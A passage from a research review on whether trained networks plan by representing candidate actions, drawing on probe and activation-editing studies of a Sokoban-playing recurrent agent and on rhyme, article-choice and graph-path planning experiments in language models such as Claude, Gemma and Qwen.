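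In a set of hand-made levels, the extra ticks can let the network correct a greedy plan. Each level has a corridor with a target square at its mouth, a box next to that target, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target brings an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first contains this push. During the waiting steps, a path grows backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the mouth, the plan for the near box changes, and the agent later pushes that box aside.

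The agent needed more waiting steps when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. The incentive to make the greedy push is the same in both cases, so a rule that only recognised a box beside a corridor would not explain the difference. The difference fits a process in which information about a consequence has to travel, square by square, to the push that would cause it.

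Changes to the walls had less consistent effects. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, and the agent formed another route each time. In five others, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three cases and kept its old plan in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. Ten examples are too few to tell how often this happens, but an agent that kept comparing all its options should have noticed the shorter route.

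### Steering the agent along the longer route

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to edit the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, it took the short one. The edit added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate movement to the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size:

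| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some runs and hardly at all in others, so their average success rates are rough estimates. The gap is still clear, especially in layer 3.

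But the "never" part of the edit is ambiguous, because later layers might respond to it either as the removal of an option or as false information that the short route is closed, much as the maze-solving network responded to a false location for the cheese. When Bush and colleagues left this part out, success fell sharply for the agent's paths but less for the box routes, so the evidence that the edits act on planned movements is better for boxes.

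An edit in another set of corridor levels avoids this ambiguity. The agent solved none of these 200 levels without waiting. Bush and colleagues edited the representation of the square at the corridor's mouth, adding the direction for stepping into the corridor, and left the representation of the near box alone. In layer 2, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the near box out of the way and solve the level. So editing the representation of a later step changed an earlier push, although the board was the same.

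### Separate channels for the map, the path and the next step

All these results depend on probes, which can pick up more than one thing. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper from Taufeeque's group, studies the network from the group's 2024 work without relying on probes. The researchers looked at each of the network's 96 channels during play and labeled most of them.

They then checked the labels by predicting each channel's values in two ways. One prediction used only the current board, meaning the positions of the agent, floor, boxes and targets. The other also used the future movements of the agent and the boxes. The last two columns give the average correlation between the predicted and actual values:

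| Group | Channels | What a strong value on a square marks | Board only | Board and future movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 8 | A target, or in some channels a box or the agent | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Box paths | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Agent paths | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movements in two or more directions | 0.23 | 0.48 |
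| Next step | 8 | The step the agent is about to take | Included in agent paths | Included in agent paths |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The map channels follow the current board closely, and knowing the future adds little to predicting them, as expected for features that describe the situation. The path channels' values are only weakly related to what is on the square now and much more strongly to what will happen there. However, because the predictions were linear, a complicated fact about the level that determines the best route would also look like information about the future.

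The next-step channels are the clearest chosen-action features in the network. Four of them mark the next step on the agent's square, one for each direction. The other four spread the result over the whole board, where the MLP takes it as input. The next-step channels predict the next action almost perfectly but nothing further ahead, while some path channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead and others predict later ones.

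To find out which channels carry information from one step to the next, the researchers erased the memory of some channels at every step and let the network recompute their values from the latest observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The map channels may still be important. Erasing their memory has little effect on them because the network can read the positions of boxes and targets from the board again at each step, whereas a half-built route is harder to recover.

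### What the edits say about probes

The researchers also edited the channels directly. At 10,000 moments of play, they changed the activations according to the channels' labels and checked whether they could make the agent take a different step of their choosing. They compared the results with edits that used the earlier probes:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-step channels, whole board | 99.7% |
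| Next-step channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path and agent-path channels | 88.1% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The next-step channels least resemble candidate actions, but they have the strongest effect on the agent's behaviour. They hold a decision that the network has already made, so changing one changes the action nearly every time. The effect of changing a path channel can still disappear in later processing. Someone who ranked features by how reliably they control the agent would therefore put the chosen-action features first, and might mistake them for the place where the network makes the choice.

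*Path Channels* attributes the probes' lower scores to their use of channels that are only spuriously correlated with the movements. Training leads a probe to use any channel that helps predict a future push, whatever that channel does in the network. The probes gave weight to these channels as well as to the path channels, so an edit along a probe's direction changes all of them together. The labelled channels did far better than the probe for the agent's own movements, but only 3.8 points better for the boxes. The margins of error for the boxes overlap, so the explanation has much less support there. Agent-path channels also score low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the moments when it was.

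### How the network builds a path

Each path channel stands for one direction, so the researchers could read much of the planning process from the filters that connect the channels. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and a target is in column 6. The box has to go right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Filters that detect boxes and targets start the path at both ends by activating the box-right channel on columns 2 and 5. Other filters then extend the path from each end until the two parts meet. One copies activity a square to the right, because a box that leaves column 2 arrives in column 3. Another copies activity a square to the left, because a box can leave column 5 only after reaching it from column 4.

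Similar filters for turns pass activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. They are weaker than the filters for straight lines, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them. The filters for straight lines would extend a path past the target, but the map channels and the input add negative values at targets and obstacles, which cancel the extra activity. In this network, features that describe the situation therefore help determine which movements remain in the plan.

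The same filters also remove paths that fail. When a path runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the path and weakens the pushes that led there. In one large level, a path growing backward from a target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall and then met another wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and the first path faded. The alternative path, which turned at the junction, then became active and reached the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

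They repeated this edit in cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The researchers think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, including the competition between directions.

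This competition takes place at each square. If $a_d(s)$ is the support for pushing a box in direction $d$ from square $s$, a simplified version of the update is

$$a_d(s) \leftarrow \sigma\Big(w\,a_d(s) - v\sum_{d' \neq d} a_{d'}(s) + e_d(s)\Big),$$

where $w$ and $v$ are positive, $e_d(s)$ is the support arriving from neighbouring squares and from the board, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until one direction is left.

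The researchers tested this in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, with similar strength. Within two steps, the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the filters between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can hold the second push while a short-term channel holds the first. After the first push, the second push moves into the short-term channel. The agent-path channels copy the box's route, shifted to where the agent must stand to push. The next-step channels then select the part of that path at the agent's current square.

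This account also predicts what happens on larger boards, where activity fades as paths get longer. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25. Four other networks trained from different starting points developed similar path channels and extension filters, and most showed clear suppression between directions.

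### The evidence on the five tests

The evidence comes from two separately trained DRC agents, Bush and colleagues' agent and the one in *Path Channels*, but they appear to work in much the same way:

| Test | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity without choice | Two routes for one box are active, and the agent uses one | Passes |
| Competition | Removing the filters between two directions leaves both routes active | Passes |
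| Sensitivity to consequences | A wall at the end of a path weakens the pushes leading to it | Passes for whether a route gets through |
| Selective effect | Editing box paths changes the agent's step | Partly tested |
| Early influence | Marking a later step into the corridor changes an earlier push | Passes |

The result on competition is the most secure, and the evidence for it is much better than any available for Leela. The suppression occurs well before the output, so the softmax can't cause it. Rescaling of the activations can't explain it either, because removing a few specific connections eliminated the suppression. The demonstration covers one level, but the filters act in every level.

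The evidence for selective effect is the weakest. No published result shows whether the map channels keep their values after an edit to a path, or whether the relative odds of the agent's other steps stay the same. Both would be easy to measure in this network.

The network may also pass the more demanding check, in which the effect of an edit depends on where the action leads. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent didn't follow an edit if the push would obviously ruin the level, such as by putting a box against a wall from which it could never reach a target. They therefore also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the success rate for the box-direction probe from 43.7% to 77.8%. Allowing three attempts would raise the rate anyway, and they didn't report how many failures involved ruined levels. But a feature that simply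 added to the score for a push should have promoted bad pushes as readily as good ones.

### One plan, a map of values or separate options

One objection is that the path channels hold a single plan that the network keeps revising. Taufeeque and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2024. They saw the decoded plan change from one route to another, but did not find two plans held at once or any representation of each plan's value. In an almost empty level, they used edits to force a roundabout route on the agent for four steps. The agent followed it during those steps, then switched to a route with fewer turns.

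But their method could easily have missed a second plan. The probe assigned only one direction to each square, so it could not detect two rival pushes from the same square. They also excluded the first five steps of each level from its training data because the plan was still forming then, but rival pushes are most likely to be present during those steps. The channels have neither limitation, and in the level with two equal routes they show both routes at the same tick.

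The objection is right about whole routes, because the channels don't record which route a push belongs to. Two routes that share a stretch of corridor share its activity, and they compete only on the square where they separate. The network's options are therefore individual pushes, such as "push the box down from this square". The features for these pushes meet the four conditions for a candidate-action feature: each refers to a particular push, can be active when the agent does something else, gains or loses support according to where the push leads, and affects what the agent does.

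Another reading is that the channels form a map of how good each movement is. *Path Channels* compares the activations to a $Q$ function, which would make them stored values rather than candidate actions. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a simpler network that solves mazes without loops using a map alone, without representing candidate actions. It works inward from the ends of the corridors. At a junction, it passes on a negative value if every branch it has filled is negative, and a positive value if one of them is positive. These values describe only which parts of the maze are dead ends, but they are enough to find the path between two goals.

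The pruning in the Sokoban network looks much like this, but the suppression between directions does not. When two routes are equally good, a map would mark both as leading to the target, and a table of values would give both a high number. The network instead eliminates one, which makes sense if the activity's function is to select what the agent will do.

The values are also poor estimates of reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step, so longer routes should have lower values, but the activations don't reflect length. The network normally picks short routes because they connect first. The researchers showed this by starting it with two half-built routes, 13 and 7 squares long. When each needed two more squares, the network picked the longer route, because straight-line filters completed it with stronger activity. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed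 two, the network picked the shorter one.

A recurrent network may separate a candidate from its value less sharply than Leela would. The activation for a push at one tick feeds the filters that test where the push leads, and the result changes the same activation at later ticks. One number can therefore represent the candidate push at first and its value later. Researchers could separate the two roles by using pairs of levels in which the push's route reaches the target in one and ends at a distant wall in the other. They would strengthen the push early on, then let the network run without further intervention. If the push survived only where its route reached the target, the network would have treated it as something to evaluate.

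*Path Channels* goes further and describes the network as a proven case of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. There is good evidence that the network represents options, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The paper describes the path activations as a learned value function, but the preference for shorter routes comes from how fast the filters work and isn't represented as a quantity anywhere in the network. How the network decides which box to push next is also unclear, and small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan. The comparison that researchers have explained is between directions for one box at one square, and it ends soon after one direction gets ahead.

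## Upcoming words in language models

A language model acts by writing tokens, and its situation is the text so far. A state feature might stand for "this line of verse is about to end" or "the last word has to rhyme with *-it*". A candidate-action feature would stand for a particular word the model might write, such as "rabbit". A logit for the next token is as uninformative as a logit for a legal chess move, so the informative cases are words the model can't write yet because other words have to come first.

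### Two rhyme words before the line begins

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the last word back through the model with a variant of the transcoder, the tool that Zhang used on Othello. They found that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, the token that separates the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. These features later helped to produce the final word. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

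Suppressing the "rabbit" features on the newline made the model write "habit" much more often. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, produced a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The same edits on other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

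These edits amount to the stricter version of the test for early influence. The first line stayed the same, but one later word replaced another, and the words in between changed to suit the new word. If the features only described the first line, editing them should not have led the model to "green".

The example also shows two candidates at once. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the same token of the same input, so the two candidates aren't an artifact of averaging. The "habit" features were active even though the model wrote "rabbit", so they don't merely record the word the model chose. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples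 from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them.

There is much less evidence that the model evaluates the two words. "Habit" may be active only because it rhymes with "grab it", just as a legal-move feature is active because the rules allow the move. An association between carrots and rabbits could then favour "rabbit" without the model assessing how well a line could lead to either word. Researchers could test for such an assessment by adding an instruction that makes "rabbit" a bad ending, such as a ban on mentioning animals, and doubling the strength of the "rabbit" features with and without it. If doubling made "rabbit" more likely by a much smaller amount under the ban, and under other instructions that ruled the word out for different reasons, later layers would probably be evaluating the word before using it.

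A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives similar readings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents a tool that translates activations into sentences. For a simple couplet, the translations of the model's activations include possible rhymes in advance and a plan to end with "rabbit". Like a probe, a translation only reads activations, so it can't by itself show that the model uses that information.

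### Two criteria for planning, and what gets past them

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns observations like these into a procedure for finding features that meet two criteria. The feature must promote a later word (future-token encoding) and affect the steps before that word (precursor influence). A feature meets the second criterion only if subtracting it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later word, and removes the later word. The paper uses the term *improvisation* for cases where a feature affects the later word only when the model writes it.

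The first criterion excludes most descriptions of the situation. A feature for "this text is Python code" influences nearly everything the model writes but doesn't promote a particular later word. The paper also excludes words that already appear in the prompt, because a feature for such a word may refer to the copy there. It also excludes cases where an edit turns the output into nonsense.

A feature for the rhyme *-it* could still meet both criteria. It promotes many words with that sound, and "habit" might be among the top few. Suppressing the feature could remove "habit" and change the words before it. The procedure would then classify the feature as a plan for "habit", although it describes a requirement that many words meet. The paper acknowledges a related problem. Some features met both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens they most promoted appeared later, and the other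 nine seemed unrelated to the task.

The researchers found no planning when they applied the procedure to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" mattered only at the last token, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion, such as "must". Two models can therefore produce equally good rhymes in different ways.

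The researchers also applied the procedure to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature for the later "1" was active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

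In another example, a feature met the criteria without being a plan. The task was to compute the $n$-th tetrahedral number, and the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The procedure detected a plan for the "2" in this formula and traced it back to the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions had the usual wording for these tasks, "Write a function to find" came before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on "find" couldn't depend on which formula it would need. Suppressing the feature changed the answer, but the feature can't have stood for a step in this particular solution.

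The version of Gemma without instruction tuning seemed to have two plans for the same task, one for "2" and one for a minus sign, which the paper describes as competing. It wrote the wrong formula, $1+2(n-1)$, but suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right one. However, both formulas contain a 2, so the "2" features don't favour the correct one. Suppressing features that promote a minus sign also makes the model less likely to write one, which would block the wrong formula even if the model hadn't compared the two formulas.

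### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word or concept, and this representation causes it to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for that word. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" in any case, so this would be forward planning only.

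They tested both parts on Qwen-3, a family of open models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model can choose the right article only if it has some information about the noun. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Performance improved gradually with size, and the model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases requiring it.

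In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences where a model had failed. The second edit also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

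The "accountant" features might have done this by adding directly to the logit for "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the edits, so that only direct contributions remained. The effects became much weaker, so the model must rely on intermediate features, apparently ones that promote "a" or "an".

This shows that information about a later word affects an earlier one, but that information could be part of the model's description of the situation. The sentence defines an accountant, so the feature may represent that the person described is an accountant. Hanna and Ameisen note that such features seem to represent the word in general, not only when the model is planning to write it. They report no sign that the model compares "accountant" with another answer. "Bookkeeper" would also fit the sentence but needs "a". If a feature for "bookkeeper" were active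 and promoted "a" while the model wrote "an accountant", that would be much better evidence of a rejected option.

Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote some neutral questions that either noun could answer. In all 23 models they tested, adding a direction for one noun to the activations at the end of a question shifted both the answer and the article. The neutral questions are well suited to testing whether features for both nouns are active in a single run, but the researchers measured how often each answer appeared instead.

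### Rhyme sounds without rhyme words

Hanna and Ameisen found mostly state features when they studied how language models write couplets. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. In one example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then brought features for the rhyme sound into the second line, where they eventually promoted a rhyming word. These features describe the position in the poem and the rhyme sound required, and they don't specify a word until late in the line.

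To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in between also changed, but with the edit still in place, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning here. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night", which might be plans for short phrases.

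Maar and colleagues reach a different conclusion from models that include the Qwen-3 family. They report backward planning in every model they tested, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their edit adds a vector at the end of the first line:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{ain}} - \bar h_{\text{ick}}),$$

where $\bar h_{\text{ain}}$ is the average activation for lines that rhyme with "pain" and $\bar h_{\text{ick}}$ the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". In Gemma2 9B, a couplet about a brick house originally ended with "every trick". After the edit, the preferred ending was "sun and rain".

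They then removed the first line, the edit and the final word, and asked the model to complete what remained of the second line. The model produced the target rhyme about as often as it recovered the original rhyme from unedited lines, and more often than chance. The words before the rhyme must therefore have made it more likely. This test may be more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the edit kept supplying the new rhyme and could have hidden a smaller contribution from the surrounding words.

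However, the vector may carry more than a sound. Lines that rhyme with "light" are often about light or the night, so the vector could change the subject, and the new subject could lead the model toward suitable words and a suitable rhyme without a plan for either. The edit also worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. There it may make the model represent "brick" as a word that rhymes with "pain". If so, the model is responding to a false description of the first line, much as the maze-solving network responded to a false location for the cheese.

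### Readable at the newline but mostly unused

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families use the rhyme information present at the newline, where Claude had its features for "rabbit" and "habit". In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the newline than from the first token of the second line. This advantage generally grew with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

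They then used activation patching. For instance, they took activations from a run where the first line ended in "a sudden sense of fear" and copied them into a run where it ended in "fright". The patch succeeded if the second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the success rates when they patched every layer at one token:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
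|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B appears to depend on the newline. The other models still get the rhyme from the last word, even though a probe could find it at both the last word and the newline. A researcher who used only probes would have reported a plan at the newline in all of the largest models. The patches can't rule out a minor role for the newline in the other models, because the original word was still available and could have overridden the newline's effect. Maar and colleagues likewise found that edits on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

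Even in Gemma-3-27B, the newline may represent a rhyme sound rather than a word. Ma and Rui traced the newline's effect on the rhyme to five attention heads, three of which attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line. Replacing only what these heads carried from that word to the newline changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, nearly as often as replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer (63%). Replacing the MLP outputs at the newline had no effect. This would be expected if the heads copied the rhyme sound to the newline and the model did not work out a list of possible words there. However, these results come from only five pairs of first lines.

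### Paths the model does not choose

Running a prompt several times can't reveal the options a model rejected. Suppose a model ends the same couplet with "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in another. Its activations are identical in both runs until it randomly samples different tokens. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about guessing games, where the number a model reports afterwards doesn't show that it picked that number in advance. Researchers have to look for the alternatives in the activations of a single run.

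In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had two correct paths from start to goal and an incorrect decoy. They compressed the activations from before the answer into short codes and measured the codes' mutual information with the correct path that the model didn't write. This was 7.6 times the mutual information with the decoy for four-node paths, but only 1.45 times for six-node paths.

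The models evidently keep some information that distinguishes the unused path from the decoy. But whether a path connects the start to the goal is a fact about the graph, so features that marked the nodes leading to the goal would give the same result. The study made no interventions and measured only averages over many graphs, so it can't show whether a model uses the unused path as an option when it chooses the other one.

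*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes a more direct test of Gemma-4-31B. The model read the rules of a small graph with two branches and answered with the letter of the better one, without writing any reasoning. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the other branch from the activations just before the answer. The first probe did worse than a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's answer. But it also failed to identify states that the prompt named explicitly, so its failure was weak evidence that the activations lacked information about rejected paths.

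An improved probe identified the state in both versions of a graph about 69% of the time. This wasn't good evidence either, because that depth had only two states, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one succeeded 82% of the time. A probe can therefore appear to read a rejected option when it is only reading the chosen one.

Sion then built pairs of graphs with two possible continuations on the unchosen branch. In one graph, the first continuation led to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other, the outcomes were swapped. The model's choice and its activations for the two labels were exactly the same in both graphs. A probe that used only these would give the same answer for both graphs, so its accuracy would be 50%. To do better, it would need information about the unchosen branch from the activations just before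 the answer.

The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, which was not distinguishable from chance. The same kind of probe identified the continuation on the chosen branch with 75.6% accuracy, so it could detect at least some information of this type. When the rules that differed came before the labels in the prompt, the activations for the labels could differ too, and accuracy for the unchosen branch rose to 70.3%. A control that used only the activations for the labels scored 44.5% on these graphs. The activations just before the answer therefore seem to contribute when combined with those for the labels, but the comparison doesn't show what they contain on their own.

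Sion does not conclude that the information is absent. The probe read one layer at one token and could have missed a small effect, and the model might have considered the other branch earlier. Still, the chance-level result contrasts with Leela, where information about a solution remains in the network after it favours another move.

### Which of the five tests researchers have run

| Test | Closest evidence | Result |
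|---|---|---|
| Activity without choice | "Habit" is active when Claude writes "rabbit"; Sion's probe finds no rejected path in Gemma-4 when the activations for the labels are the same in both graphs | Passes in Claude, not detected in Gemma-4 under that control |
| Competition | Suppressing "rabbit" leads to "habit", and suppressing a minus sign leads to another formula | Not shown |
| Sensitivity to consequences | None that changes only how well a candidate word would work out | Apparently not run |
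| Selective effect | Claude still tends to rhyme after researchers suppress "rabbit" | Partly tested |
| Early influence | Replacing one planned word with another changes the words before it | Passes the stricter version in Claude |

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write "habit" more often, which is evidence that the effect was selective. If the features had represented the rhyme sound, suppressing them should have made "habit" less likely too, so the model probably still represented the required sound. A fuller test would probe for that sound after the edit and check whether the relative odds of the other possible endings stayed the same.

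The same experiment could test whether candidate words compete, with "rabbit" suppressing "habit" inside the model. If so, removing the "rabbit" features in an early layer should strengthen the "habit" features in later layers, before the model writes anything. If their strength stays the same, the model may write "habit" only because the strongest alternative was removed.
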